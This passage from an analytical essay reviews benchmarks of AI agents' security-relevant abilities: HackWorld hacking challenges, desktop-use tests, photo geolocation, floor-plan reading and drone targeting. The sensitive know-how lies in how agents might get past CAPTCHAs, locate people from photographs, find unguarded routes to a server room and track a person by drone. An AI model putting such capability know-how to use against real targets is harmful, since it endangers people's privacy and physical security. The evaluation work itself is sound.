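The paper's averages (3.89%, 3.97% and 3.17%) are unreliable because they don't match its own results. The first can be reproduced by dividing by five models instead of six, but the other two can't be reproduced with either number. The paper reports that the accessibility tree modestly improved some models' results, but by raw counts it made no difference to the total.

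The paper's appendix gives results by challenge for the four Claude models on 34 of the 36 challenges, though it credits Claude 4 Opus with one more success than the main results do. Twenty-eight of these challenges went unsolved by every model in every format, so they provide no evidence about which format is better. Two easy challenges account for 15 of the 21 successes. The three models that solved anything made nine attempts in total at each of the two, across all formats, and succeeded eight times at one and seven times at the other, which left little room for improvement. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the remaining four challenges, where those models succeeded in six of 36 attempts.

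This is a floor effect, and a significance test doesn't correct for it. Ren and colleagues ran a one-way analysis of variance, a standard test for differences between groups, and found none between the formats. But if a new format had doubled every model's screenshot score, so that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 8 challenges instead of 4, the same test comparing the six old scores with the six new ones would give p = 0.44. This means that two equally good formats would produce a gap at least that large 44% of the time. The models' scores differ so much from one another that the test would not detect even a doubling.

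Every format also included the full screenshot, a limit of the design that more challenges would not fix. The experiment therefore tested whether labels help an agent that already has the picture, and no condition changed how well the agent could see it. The score is also less sensitive to perception because the checker is lenient enough to allow some misreading.

The notes on individual failures are better evidence for the authors' view. Agents found useful clues in a site's files but didn't use them. They switched to another tool after a minor error instead of fixing it, or repeated the same useless action until they ran out of steps. These look like failures of planning. Other notes are less clear. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet opened the browser and three security programs but never used what they displayed, and it is unclear from the note whether it didn't think to read the output or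 couldn't read it. Some notes also mention command-line programs, so the agents evidently typed commands into a terminal window and then had to read the replies as a picture.

The small counts also weaken the paper's other comparisons. When Ren and colleagues disabled the security tools, the total for six models fell from nine solved challenges to five. They take this as confirmation that the tools are critical, but no model's count changed by more than two. Claude 4 Opus's count differed by the same amount between two sets of results for the same format, with two challenges solved from plain screenshots in the main results and none in a later table.

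### Zeros, refusals and the missing terminal run

Claude 4 Sonnet failed every challenge in all three formats, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11 in total. The gap is too consistent to be luck. Ren and colleagues take it as a warning against assuming that newer models do better at such tasks.

A model might also score zero because it declines to hack. One hint of this is that Claude 4 Sonnet used the security tools in only 44% of its runs with plain screenshots and 17% of those with numbered marks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet used them in about nine runs out of ten. But in 32 of the 34 failure notes for Claude 4 Sonnet with plain screenshots, the reason given is that it got stuck in a meaningless loop, and no refusal appears in the notes for any model. Refusals are therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the zeros. They can't be ruled out, because the paper gives no separate count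 of them, and a model that keeps avoiding the obvious next step could look like one that is stuck in a loop.

Ren and colleagues did not run any of their models on the same 36 challenges from a terminal, which is the comparison that matters most for terminal-based scores. Without it, a score of 4 out of 36 could mean that working through a screen severely handicaps the models, or that they would have failed most of the challenges anyway. Published scores on the source benchmarks cannot settle this, because they cover different selections of tasks with different budgets. One current model could attempt each challenge with a shell, with a screen and with both, under the same limit on time or tokens. This experiment would be easy to run, since all 36 challenges already exist in a form that works in a shell.

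Nobody appears to have published a HackWorld result for a 2026 model. The existing scores show what agents could do in 2025, before models began to finish AISI's cyber ranges on their own, so they don't establish a limit on what current agents can do.

### What has changed since

AI agents have become much better at ordinary computer use. The usual test is OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, that take a person a median of about two minutes. Ren and colleagues list Claude 4 Sonnet at 43.9% on it. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a version called OSWorld-Verified. Scores are lower on harder variants, though sometimes not by much. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), whose tasks average 9.2 subgoals that the agent must complete in order, reports 75.7% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

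OSWorld 2.0 is a much bigger step, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an old web portal, which involves sorting receipts, checking bank records and handling a new email that changes the task halfway through. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which are used to calculate two scores. Epoch AI, a research institute, defines binary accuracy as the share of tasks in which every checkpoint is passed, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints passed.

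Agents' partial scores are much higher than their completion rates. The best agent in the June paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. If completed tasks count as 100%, its unfinished tasks averaged about 43%. Steel.dev, which tracks leaderboards, lists two later results. In a run by Snorkel, which co-authored the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the tasks and had a partial score of 68.3%. Meta reports 32.0% and 66.9% for its own model, Muse Spark 1.3.

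The full-completion score is more comparable to hacking results than the partial score, because a CTF checker gives no credit for partial progress toward the flag. The partial score still matters for risk, since an intruder who completes half an attack may already have stolen something.

OSWorld 2.0 also offers better evidence on perception than HackWorld, because its partial scores are well above zero. *OSWorld 2.0* finds that the agents carry out individual actions well and fail mostly because they forget constraints, miss information that arrives during the task, guess when they should ask, and skip checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. These findings fit the diagnosis in *HackWorld*, though they come from office work.

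Perception plays a larger role in another experiment. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inspected 80 failures by GPT-5.4 on desktop tasks performed through the screen. The model got the sequence of operations wrong in 61.3% of them and failed to find or reach the right menu, setting or control in the other 38.7%. The second kind of failure can come from misreading the screen or from not knowing where a program keeps its options, so 38.7% is an upper limit on the share caused by misreading in this sample.

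Neither OSWorld 2.0 score measures whether an agent can get past a CAPTCHA, a small test (such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus) that websites use to try to keep out automated programs. The benchmark runs its own copies of 31 web services, partly to avoid the blocks that real sites use against bots. This makes the results repeatable, but it removes an obstacle that an intruder would meet when registering accounts or logging in to real services. D in the score function therefore doesn't include this situation.

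### Going around the screen

A serious objection to testing hacking agents through a graphical interface is that an agent with a shell can often skip the web page and send requests straight to the server. If that always worked, a terminal-based test would miss nothing, and HackWorld would only be making agents use a harder method.

Evidence from office tasks partly supports this. *WeaveBench* (2026) reports that a command-line agent with no access to the screen solved most tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark built for screen use. It was about as accurate as a screenshot-based agent using the same model, and it needed far fewer steps.

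Zhou and colleagues got a less favourable result for the command line. They gave screen agents and command-line agents the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, with the same starting files and final checks. The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1%, and the best command-line agent, the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. The gap was wider when the same model used both interfaces. GPT-5.4 passed 24.3% through commands, and two Claude models passed about half as many tasks through commands as through the screen, or fewer.

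The main reason is that the rules let the command-line agents change a program's files only through a fixed set of ready-made commands and barred them from writing their own code to do it. Those commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the checkpoints. After the researchers added the missing commands, the pass rate rose to 69.3%, above the best screen agent. The researchers knew what the final checks required when they added the commands, so they present this figure as an upper bound, but it still suggests that the command-line agents had been held back mainly by a lack of commands.

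An agent attacking through a shell faces no such rules and can write any code, so the WeaveBench result is the closer guide to hacking. It suggests that a terminal-based score loses little accuracy when the weakness is in how a server handles requests. HackWorld's scores probably understate what its models could have done if they could choose their interface.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated security testing, says that many vulnerabilities depend on interaction with the interface and can't be reached by requests alone. An example would be a flaw that appears only after the page's code has run in a browser and the user has clicked through several stages. An agent may not need to see the screen to reach such a flaw, because programs such as Playwright let it run a real browser from code, press buttons by name and read the resulting text. The review cites a security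 agent that uses Playwright. A terminal-based test can therefore cover many of these flaws if its designers install a browser and the software to control it.

In the remaining cases, the information exists only as a picture. A remote-desktop connection may send the agent only an image of another machine's screen and accept only mouse and keyboard input, and some operator screens in factories work similarly. A web page may draw its text as graphics, so the words do not appear in its code. A CAPTCHA deliberately hides its answer in an image. Some attacks depend on what a person sees, such as an invisible button placed over a visible one, and an agent that reads only the code may not notice that the two overlap. In all of these cases, a shell agent can sometimes save the image and run text recognition on it, but the conversion loses information and takes time. A locked public kiosk is harder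 still, because an intruder standing in front of it starts without a shell.

Real attackers can switch between a shell and a screen as the target requires, and a harness can let agents do the same. *WeaveBench* adds one screenshot tool and nine mouse and keyboard actions to an ordinary command-line agent, and its tasks require both interfaces. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) instead adds a shell for agents working on OSWorld 2.0, where the main official results typically come from screen actions alone. Neither benchmark is about hacking, but a cyber evaluation could also give agents both interfaces. It would have to include targets that need the screen, because otherwise an agent could pass every task through the shell without showing whether it can use the screen.

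## Photographs and floor plans as security information

Photographs and floor plans differ from screenshots of programs because they show buildings, about which computers record very little. A server log lists which machines connected and when, and source code defines how a program behaves, but neither normally shows that the server is in a basement room with a second door.

A photograph may show a security assessor where a place is, even without the coordinates that phones store in image files, and what equipment is there, such as a camera, a lock or a badge reader. A floor plan shows which rooms connect and through which doors. Some of these facts also exist as text, in an equipment inventory or a schedule of doors, which a shell agent can read as easily as a log. The picture matters when no such record exists, or when the assessor wants to check that the record matches the building.

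### Locating a photograph

Of these abilities, researchers have measured photo geolocation most thoroughly. The model has to use clues such as plants, road signs and building styles to work out where a picture was taken. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, September 2026) tested models on 6,000 Flickr photographs from around the world. The models got no coordinates and no tools, so they could not search the web. Anthropic left out pictures that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups.

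| Model | Median error | Guesses within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Anthropic had no human results for these photographs, so it used published results from GeoGuessr instead, an online game in which players guess locations from Google Street View. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km, compared with 1,714 km for players in the Gold Division. Anthropic concludes that frontier models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. The comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures, all taken from roads, and could move around the scene. Memorisation is less of a concern because a second set of photographs, newer than the models' training data, gave a similar distribution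 of results.

A model with a median error of 37 km can often identify the right region but not the building. For a security assessment, the share of guesses within 1 km is more useful, and it ranks the models differently. Kimi K3, an open-weights model, has the same median error as Sonnet 5 but places 1.7 times as many pictures within 1 km.

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study that tests for more precise locations and compares models directly with people. The researchers photographed 500 scenes in California with iPhones, including staged selfies and private homes. They counted a guess as precise if it fell within 564 metres, the radius that California's privacy law uses. The 268 non-experts they recruited online achieved this for 6.0% of the photographs, GPT-5 for 17.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 19.7%. These percentages depend on how often a model answers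 as well as on its ability. GPT-5 gave a usable address for 78% of the photographs, but Claude Sonnet 4 did so for less than a quarter, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it could locate them.

Georgia Tech (2026) reports another experiment, in which a team of top human players, including the reigning GeoGuessr world champion, located Street View scenes with 96% accuracy, compared with 90% for the best model. It does not specify how close a guess had to be. The models did much worse at explaining their answers. *GeoRC* (2026), the paper on this experiment, compares their explanations with 800 written by the experts. Small open-weights models scored only slightly better than a language model that invented explanations from the location alone, without seeing the picture.

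The larger models' explanations also contained invented details. James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that he thinks the models recognise a place first and look for supporting evidence afterwards. An auditor can't rely on such an explanation, because an audit finding needs evidence that others can check.

Scores also depend heavily on the type of picture. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues tested 25 models on four sets of images in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025). The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts.

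Tools can help too. *GEO-Detective* (2025) presents an agent with tools for this task that was more accurate on difficult pictures and cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, the investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 tests in June 2025 with its own holiday photographs, and Google Lens, an ordinary image search tool, beat most of the language models. Anthropic's scores come from models without tools, so they may understate what an agent with web access could do.

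### Recognising objects and finding out about them

After identifying a device in a photograph, an assessor often also needs to find out what it does. AgentVista is a benchmark of such multi-step visual tasks, though it isn't about security. For example, an agent may have to match a photograph of wiring to a diagram and then check the repair against online documentation.

*AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started with more than 300,000 images and ended with 209 tasks. It removed tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve without tools and tasks that did not depend on the picture. The agent gets one or more images and a question with a short, checkable answer. It has 30 turns, in which it can search the web, search for images, open web pages and run code, for example to crop or enlarge the picture.

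The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 57 tasks, or 27.3%. Experts need about 30 minutes per task, but Su and colleagues don't report human accuracy, so it's unclear how far the models are behind people. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

Gemini 3 Pro gained mostly from search, scoring 18.2% with no tools, 20.1% with image processing alone and 26.3% with search alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.4% both without tools and with search alone, but 17.2% with image processing. The gap between the two models therefore depends on which tools the harness offers.

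Misreading the picture was the most common cause of failure in all four models that Su and colleagues examined. The agents could often zoom in on the right area but failed if the picture was blurry or the important detail was subtle. (Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, assigned the causes, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

Repeated attempts raised the share of tasks Gemini 3 Flash solved from 21.1% with one attempt to 51.7% when at least one of 16 attempts had to be right. When the model had to pick the best of its own 16 answers, it scored only 30.6%. The relevant figure depends on whether the user can check the answers. An auditor who can walk over to a device and read its label can use a list of candidates, while an agent working alone has to pick one.

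### Architectural drawings

Models are worse at reading floor plans than their skill with photographs would suggest. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to count the doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets on 120 floor plans, and scored only exact counts as correct. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall. It counted bedrooms correctly on 89% of the plans and toilets on 82%, but doors on only 39% and windows on 34%. GPT-5.2 counted doors correctly on 28% of the plans and Claude Opus 4.5 on 16%.

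The likely reason is that plans often label bedrooms and toilets in words, while doors and windows are symbols that vary from one drawing to the next. Some errors may also have come from the counting rules. A double door counts as two and a sliding glass door counts as a window, so a model could identify every opening correctly and still be marked wrong.

Kondratenko and colleagues also asked 192 questions about 21 drawings. The best models correctly answered up to 95% of the questions about printed text. On spatial questions, such as which rooms adjoin or how to get from one to another, the top models scored between 60% and just under 80%. The paper gives no human baseline for either test. Kondratenko and colleagues warn against relying on models alone for analyses that depend on the layout, such as checking fire escapes. A security auditor would want similar information.

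The similarly named *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work on drawings through a shell. It has 196 tasks built from real construction documents, many of them with planted errors. Agents running in Codex and Claude Code could use standard command-line PDF programs, write their own code and turn pages into images. Each agent attempted each task once, and this benchmark also has no human baseline.

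The four models were fairly good at locating a particular detail in a set of documents, scoring 67% to 83% with the standard tools and 83% to 100% with extra software that had converted the drawings into structured text. They did much worse at checking whether a note on a drawing described the object its arrow pointed to. In two of the 14 tasks of this type, the error was detectable from the text alone, and the models caught it essentially every time. Ten others required looking at the drawing, and the models averaged 5% on those.

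That breakdown doesn't fully match the paper's main results, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on all 14 tasks with the standard tools and so can't have caught the two easy errors. The contrast is still large on the main results alone. With those tools, 14 of the four models' 56 attempts succeeded. Even if all 14 successes were on tasks that required looking, the success rate on those tasks would be only 35%.

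The way the agents read PDFs explains part of the problem. In 77% of all runs, they used a program that extracts the text and loses most of the layout. As in the media experiments, this works when the answer survives as text. The agents in Codex turned pages into images in 96% of their runs, compared with 32% for those in Claude Code, but did no better on the visual tasks. Adding an image viewer to a terminal-based test therefore would not ensure that an agent could read a floor plan.

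### Does every route pass a badge reader?

Suppose an auditor wants to check a company's claim that nobody can walk from the street to the server room without passing a badge reader. The invented building below has 12 doors, all of which open from both sides.

| Door | Connects | Badge reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Street and lobby | No |
| 2 | Lobby and corridor | Yes |
| 3 | Lobby and meeting room | No |
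| 4 | Meeting room and corridor | Yes |
| 5 | Corridor and office | No |
| 6 | Corridor and kitchen | No |
| 7 | Corridor and server room | Yes |
| 8 | Street and loading bay | No |
| 9 | Loading bay and kitchen | Yes |
| 10 | Loading bay and store room | No |
| 11 | Store room and server room | No |
| 12 | Office and kitchen | No |

The table describes a graph in which each room is a point, the street is another point, and each door is a line joining two points. Let V be the set of points, E the set of doors and R the set of doors with readers. The company's claim is true exactly when the graph (V, E \ R), which keeps only the doors without readers, contains no path from the street to the server room.

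To check this, the auditor crosses out doors 2, 4, 7 and 9 and sees which rooms are still reachable from the street. The lobby and the meeting room are, but they lead nowhere else. The loading bay is also reachable, and from there doors 10 and 11 lead through the store room to the server room, so the claim is false.

An agent with a shell could write a program for this check in seconds. The hard part is turning the drawing into the table, and an evaluator who types out the table has already done this for the agent.

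The badge log contains much less. It records only the time, the badge and the door when someone uses one of the four readers, so the other eight doors never appear in it. If a second building were identical except for a solid wall in place of door 11, the company's claim would be true there. Both buildings could produce the same log, so even a very capable agent could not tell them apart from the log alone.

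Other records can raise suspicion, for example by showing that someone logged in at a keyboard inside the server room without having used a badge. But that person may have followed a colleague through door 7, and nothing in these records points to the store room. The floor plan does, although it may be out of date. A recent photograph could show whether door 11 is now bricked up or has a reader.

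An agent that rarely misreads a door can still often misread a floor plan. If it reads each door on a 12-door plan correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, it reads the whole plan correctly with probability p¹². For p = 0.95 that is 0.54, so the agent would misread at least one door on almost half of such plans. To read the whole plan correctly 95% of the time, it would need to read each door correctly 99.6% of the time.

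Misreading one door doesn't always change the verdict. The agent will find the open route if it reads doors 8, 10 and 11 correctly, which happens 0.95³, or 86%, of the time. In the other 14% of cases, it may miss one of these doors or see a reader that isn't there, and wrongly tell the auditor that the building is secure. The 54% figure is therefore too pessimistic for this question, but most of the remaining errors are dangerous because they hide an open route.

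The errors may also be correlated. If the drawing uses an unfamiliar symbol for a badge reader, the agent could misread every reader in the same way. In the extreme case, where it gets either all 12 doors right or all 12 wrong, the whole plan is right 95% of the time. Correlation also makes repeated readings less useful. With independent errors, reading every door three times and taking the majority answer would raise the chance of a correct plan from 54% to 92%, but an agent that has misunderstood a symbol will probably misunderstand it again.

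AECV-Bench suggests that 95% accuracy per door is optimistic. Gemini 3 Pro counted the doors correctly on 39% of the benchmark's plans, which would imply about 92% accuracy per door if every plan had 12 doors and errors never cancelled out. Counting is also easier than the audit. A model can count a door without knowing which rooms it joins or whether it has a reader, and the total is still right if the model misses one door and invents another. Models newer than those in the benchmark may read plans better, though.

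### Reading a picture and looking for one

If general vision benchmarks already measure how well models read photographs and plans, a separate security test might seem unnecessary. For reading itself, that is largely true. A door symbol looks the same to an architect and an auditor, and repeating AECV-Bench with security-themed questions would add little. But an agent has to do more than read in order to reach a correct verdict from a plan:

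P(correct verdict from the plan) = P(opens the plan) × P(reads it correctly, once open) × P(uses it correctly, once read)

General benchmarks mostly measure how well a model interprets images it has been given. According to Epoch AI's page on its photo geolocation test, *GeoBench*, the prompt encourages the model to look for visual clues and then asks for coordinates. AECV-Bench gives the model a plan and rules for counting, and AgentVista attaches the relevant images to each question. In an audit, the agent may not have been told that the answer is in a drawing. AEC-Bench comes closer to this situation, since some of its tasks require a search through many documents. Mankodiya and colleagues found that agents often failed before the main reasoning step because they could not find the right sheet or document.

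The middle term could also be higher in practice than in a benchmark, because an agent looking for information can collect several pictures of the same place. Gemini 3 Pro solved 36.8% of the AgentVista tasks that had multiple images and 23.7% of those that had one. These were different tasks, so the extra images may not account for the whole gap, but Su and colleagues think additional views often supply missing details.

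There is some evidence that models look for useful information without instructions to do so. In a separate test, Anthropic asked models to estimate where people lived from a week of their social media posts. The models regularly tried to identify the people too, although they were asked only for a location. This was a text task with a search tool, so it doesn't show that a model would open a floor plan unprompted.

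Good results on direct questions also don't guarantee good results on a whole investigation. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a review by Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), cites two text-based tests with contrasting results. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4o scored 91%, compared with an average of 72% for human security experts. On a test based on analysts' actual work, no model described complex attackers or wrote reports well enough for analysts to accept.

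The review's summary of its contributions singles out only one multimodal study from the 74 it collected, and that study concerns attacks on location privacy. The review lists multimodal processing among the gaps that future research should fill, although open-source intelligence is a field where one would expect to see research on agents that find and use photographs.

This is weak evidence that the research doesn't exist, because of how Palmieri and colleagues searched. Their search terms include "named entity recognition" and "dark web" but not "image", "photo", "video", "vision" or "multimodal". They also started from a hand-picked collection of papers in twelve folders, none of them about images, and they acknowledge that others could not fully reproduce the selection. Fourteen of the 74 studies apply language models to unrelated subjects such as surgery and drug discovery. The geolocation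 papers by Luo and colleagues and by Grainge and colleagues, as well as *GEO-Detective* and *GeoRC*, had all appeared by January 2026, before or during the review's search period. The literature on photographs is clearly larger than the review suggests, although those four papers test how well models identify where a picture was taken, not whether an agent would look for pictures during a security assessment.

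Testers could measure the missing terms with pairs of buildings like the two above. The agent would get a folder of logs, configuration files and drawings, and a question, which wouldn't mention the drawings, about whether the access rules hold. The pair would be identical except that one plan would show door 11 and the other would show a wall in its place. The agent would pass only if it answered correctly for both. An agent that never opened the plan would pass at most a quarter of such pairs, however it guessed. Testers could check the agent's commands to see whether it had opened the plan, and run it again with the door table typed out to see whether it could reach the right verdict without having to read the plan.

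## Drone video and robot control

Unlike a floor plan, the view from a drone's camera changes whenever the drone moves, and it can change even when the drone stays still. Results on a test of physical control therefore depend partly on how fast the model responds. They also depend on the control interface, meaning the level at which the model commands the machine. At the lowest level, the model sets the force of each motor many times a second. At the highest, it gives an instruction such as "fly to the gate" and another program flies the drone.

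The control interface is part of the harness H in the score function because it determines the set of permitted actions A. Several experiments from 2026 changed the interface while keeping the same model, and some scores changed by as much as the gap between a weak model and a strong one.

### Programming a drone

Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs ran Project Pilot in 2026 to see whether a model could make a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Anthropic chose this task because it has legitimate uses, such as search and rescue, but can also be abused. Andon Labs turned the task into Drone-Bench, a simulated benchmark with five sub-tasks.

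| Sub-task | What the model's software has to do |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a flat map of obstacles |
| Localize | Work out where on the map the drone is from its current view |
| Navigate | Plan a route between rooms and fly it, correcting for imprecise controls |
| Detect | Find the target person in the video, using a reference photograph |
| Follow | Keep the person in the centre of the picture and at a steady distance |

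In Drone-Bench, the model writes software that processes the video and steers the drone, then submits it for scoring. The model does not steer the drone frame by frame itself. The benchmark is therefore close to a coding test, although the code has to handle camera input and walls.

For each sub-task, people at Andon Labs wrote a reference solution with the help of coding agents. A model passes if it does at least as well. These people were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, so the baseline is neither what someone could do without AI nor the best that people and AI could achieve together. Still, with all five reference solutions, the drone completed the task from start to finish.

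Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models generally got further. Anthropic advised on the benchmark but had no access to it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching the baseline in at least one of ten simulations on every sub-task except Reconstruct, where it reached about 47% of the baseline. Its average result reached the baseline on only three of the five sub-tasks. Anthropic estimates that models' consistent performance trails their best performance by about six months.

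Best-of-ten results can make a model look much more reliable than it is. A model that succeeds in 20% of runs has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. As with repeated attempts on AgentVista, the best run is useful mainly when the user can check the results, here by testing each program in a simulator.

Andon Labs' partner also tried Fable 5's software on the real drone. The software detected and followed a person noticeably better than the reference solution, but it could not fly the drone between rooms. In one recording, the drone heads for what the software has identified as a doorway and flies into a wall. Anthropic attributes the failure to errors in the reconstruction that spread to localization and navigation.

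A model can pass the benchmark's Navigate test and still fail to navigate an actual office. This is probably because the test came with a usable map, while on the real drone the model had to make its own. The earlier question of whether a model can read a finished floor plan therefore doesn't apply to the drone.

Anthropic calls reconstruction the missing piece and expects end-to-end success to suddenly be within reach once models can do it. The reference solutions partly support this by showing that five good components are enough. But Fable 5 passed four sub-tasks at best and was also inconsistent on one of them, and each unreliable step lowers the chance of completing the whole chain. Models that can do reconstruction might therefore complete a flight occasionally well before they can do so reliably.

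Anthropic acknowledges that the drone moved slowly, that the tests used only one office floor plan and few people, and that nobody tested the software outdoors or in a crowd. It considers the results a real signal of where capabilities are heading, but says that measuring operational capability would take more realistic and varied experiments.

### Choosing each movement

In other drone benchmarks, the model itself steers the drone, choosing a movement after each picture it receives. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents one called MissionBench, which has 120 missions in five simulated environments. Most missions require the agent to report something, such as a car's number plate, or inspect something up close. The rest require it to perform a physical action, such as dropping a package or landing, or to patrol a route.

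At each step, the model sees the current picture and up to two earlier ones. It replies with one of eight movements, such as "forward" or "turn left", and a distance or angle. It gets 20 steps, or 50 on patrols, and has to declare when the mission is complete. There is no penalty for thinking slowly, because the limit is on steps rather than time.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues ran 22 models on 30 of the missions, three times each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 34.8%, and most of the others on less than 10%. Two people who used the same pictures and text commands as the models succeeded on 70.0%, and three people who flew with a keyboard succeeded on 84.4%.

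The interface therefore handicaps people too, especially on patrols. People succeeded on 16.7% of patrols with the models' interface and 88.9% with a keyboard, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 33.3%. Without the keyboard results, a reader could easily conclude that people are bad at flying patrols. The test included only three patrol missions, so these percentages come from a handful of flights.

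The choice of checker also affects the measured success rate. A language model judged whether each report matched the expected answer. In 150 decisions that the researchers reviewed by hand, it accepted no wrong reports and rejected 6% of the correct ones. Requiring an exact match, as a capture-the-flag checker does, would have cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 34.8% to 19.1%, mostly because of differences in wording.

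Navaratnarajah and colleagues also tested whether perception explains the scores. They showed the models the first picture from each of ten missions and asked them to draw a box around the target and estimate its distance. Box accuracy had a correlation of 0.46 with progress toward the target in the full missions, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in progress between models. Claude Opus 4.6 judged distances best but completed only 3.3% of the missions. The researchers conclude that perception is necessary but probably not the main bottleneck.

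The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost zero on the boxes, yet it made more progress toward its targets than all but three of the other models. A model that could not find the target would be unlikely to do that, so some of the box scores may reflect differences in how models write coordinates. If so, the link between perception and success could be stronger than the reported 0.46. Testing a model on the first picture also doesn't measure whether it recognises the target later, from another angle.

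### Moving targets

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a time limit. In its benchmark, DroneCATS, the drone has 300 seconds to reach a named target. The target may start behind the drone, and it moves in half of the tasks. The model has four actions: fly a stated distance toward a point in the picture, turn, stop to think, or declare arrival. A simple control program converts each choice into flight. The run succeeds if the model declares arrival while the target is visible and close enough, usually within five metres outdoors.

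The best of the ten models tested on DroneCATS, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded in 64.4% of runs. This is almost twice the top score on MissionBench, but the two benchmarks tested different leading models. Four Qwen3.5 models were tested on both, so their scores are a better comparison. The largest scored 39.4% on DroneCATS and 10.0% on MissionBench, the next 21.2% and 3.3%, the third 6.2% and 1.1%, and the smallest zero on both. DroneCATS is therefore easier, at least for these models, probably because the drone only has to reach something and declare arrival. A MissionBench agent usually also has to find a good viewpoint or read a detail.

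The next table combines the published DroneCATS results by type of target. Each model made 80 runs with stationary targets and 80 with moving ones.

| Model | Typical reply time | Successes, stationary target | Successes, moving target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 s | 62 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 s | 42 | 32 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 2.0 s | 44 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 s | 37 | 51 |
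| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 s | 42 | 21 |

Among the first four models, all closed frontier models, the slower the model, the worse it did on moving targets relative to stationary ones. Park and colleagues attribute this to reply time. The benchmark's settings make that plausible, even though the targets move at only 0.3 metres a second outdoors. One action moves the drone at most 3 metres, which takes 2.5 seconds. With Gemini 3.7 Flash's reply time added, the drone takes 6 seconds to cover 3 metres, so it gains 0.2 metres a second on a target moving directly away from it. With GPT-5's shorter reply time, it gains almost 0.5 metres a second.

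Reply time can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3.5-27B was faster than any of the four but had half as many successes when the target moved. GPT-5 did better on moving targets than on stationary ones, which fast replies alone would not cause. Some stationary targets were benches and other fixtures with near-identical neighbours, so they may have been harder to identify. Adding an artificial delay to one model's replies would separate the effect of reply time from other differences between the models.

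Some models flew well but failed to declare arrival. Qwen3.5-9B came close enough to the target in 63.1% of its runs but succeeded in only 21.2%. A hacking agent that finds the flag but never submits it fails in the same way. The score is correct under the rules, but it understates how well the model can fly.

Park and colleagues also trained a very small model, Cosmos3-Edge-2B, on flight decisions that they derived from public photographs with depth measurements. Its success rate in simulation rose from zero to 31.2%. On a real drone, it succeeded in 11 of 20 flights, compared with 9 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 6 for Claude Opus 5. These totals are too close to establish which model is better, but the results differed by type of target. Gemini succeeded in 9 of 10 flights to stationary targets and in none of 10 to moving ones, while the small model succeeded in 6 flights to stationary targets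 and 5 to moving ones. Video and radio links add a delay to every step on a real drone, which hurts slow models most.

### Pilots and commanders

A second experiment in DroneCATS gives the same model two different interfaces. Four drones have to share a job, such as finding which of four cars has a certain number plate. In one set-up, the model sees all four camera images and chooses every movement itself. In the other, it writes an instruction for each drone, and a separate copy of Gemini Robotics-ER 2 flies each one.

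GPT-5 succeeded in 4 of 30 runs as a pilot and 18 as a commander. Claude Opus 5 went from 14 to 26, and the smallest Qwen model from 1 to 15. Every model did better as a commander except the small model Park and colleagues had trained to fly, which succeeded once in each role. That model had the highest success rate on the single real drone and the lowest as a commander, so the models' ranking depends on the interface.

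Part of the gain comes from handing the flying to a model that is good at it. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 gives the cleanest comparison because it does the flying in both set-ups. Its successes rose from 16 to 23, a smaller gain that could be partly luck. Speed probably also contributed. When a frontier model flew all four drones, the group moved only about eight times a minute, compared with 29 times when each drone had its own pilot.

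The hardest task also tested the commanders' reasoning, because the drones had to read three numbers in different places and go to the corridor marked with their sum. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, and no other commander succeeded in more than 4. When the other commanders succeeded, they had often sent a drone to the right place by chance.

### Drone missions without video

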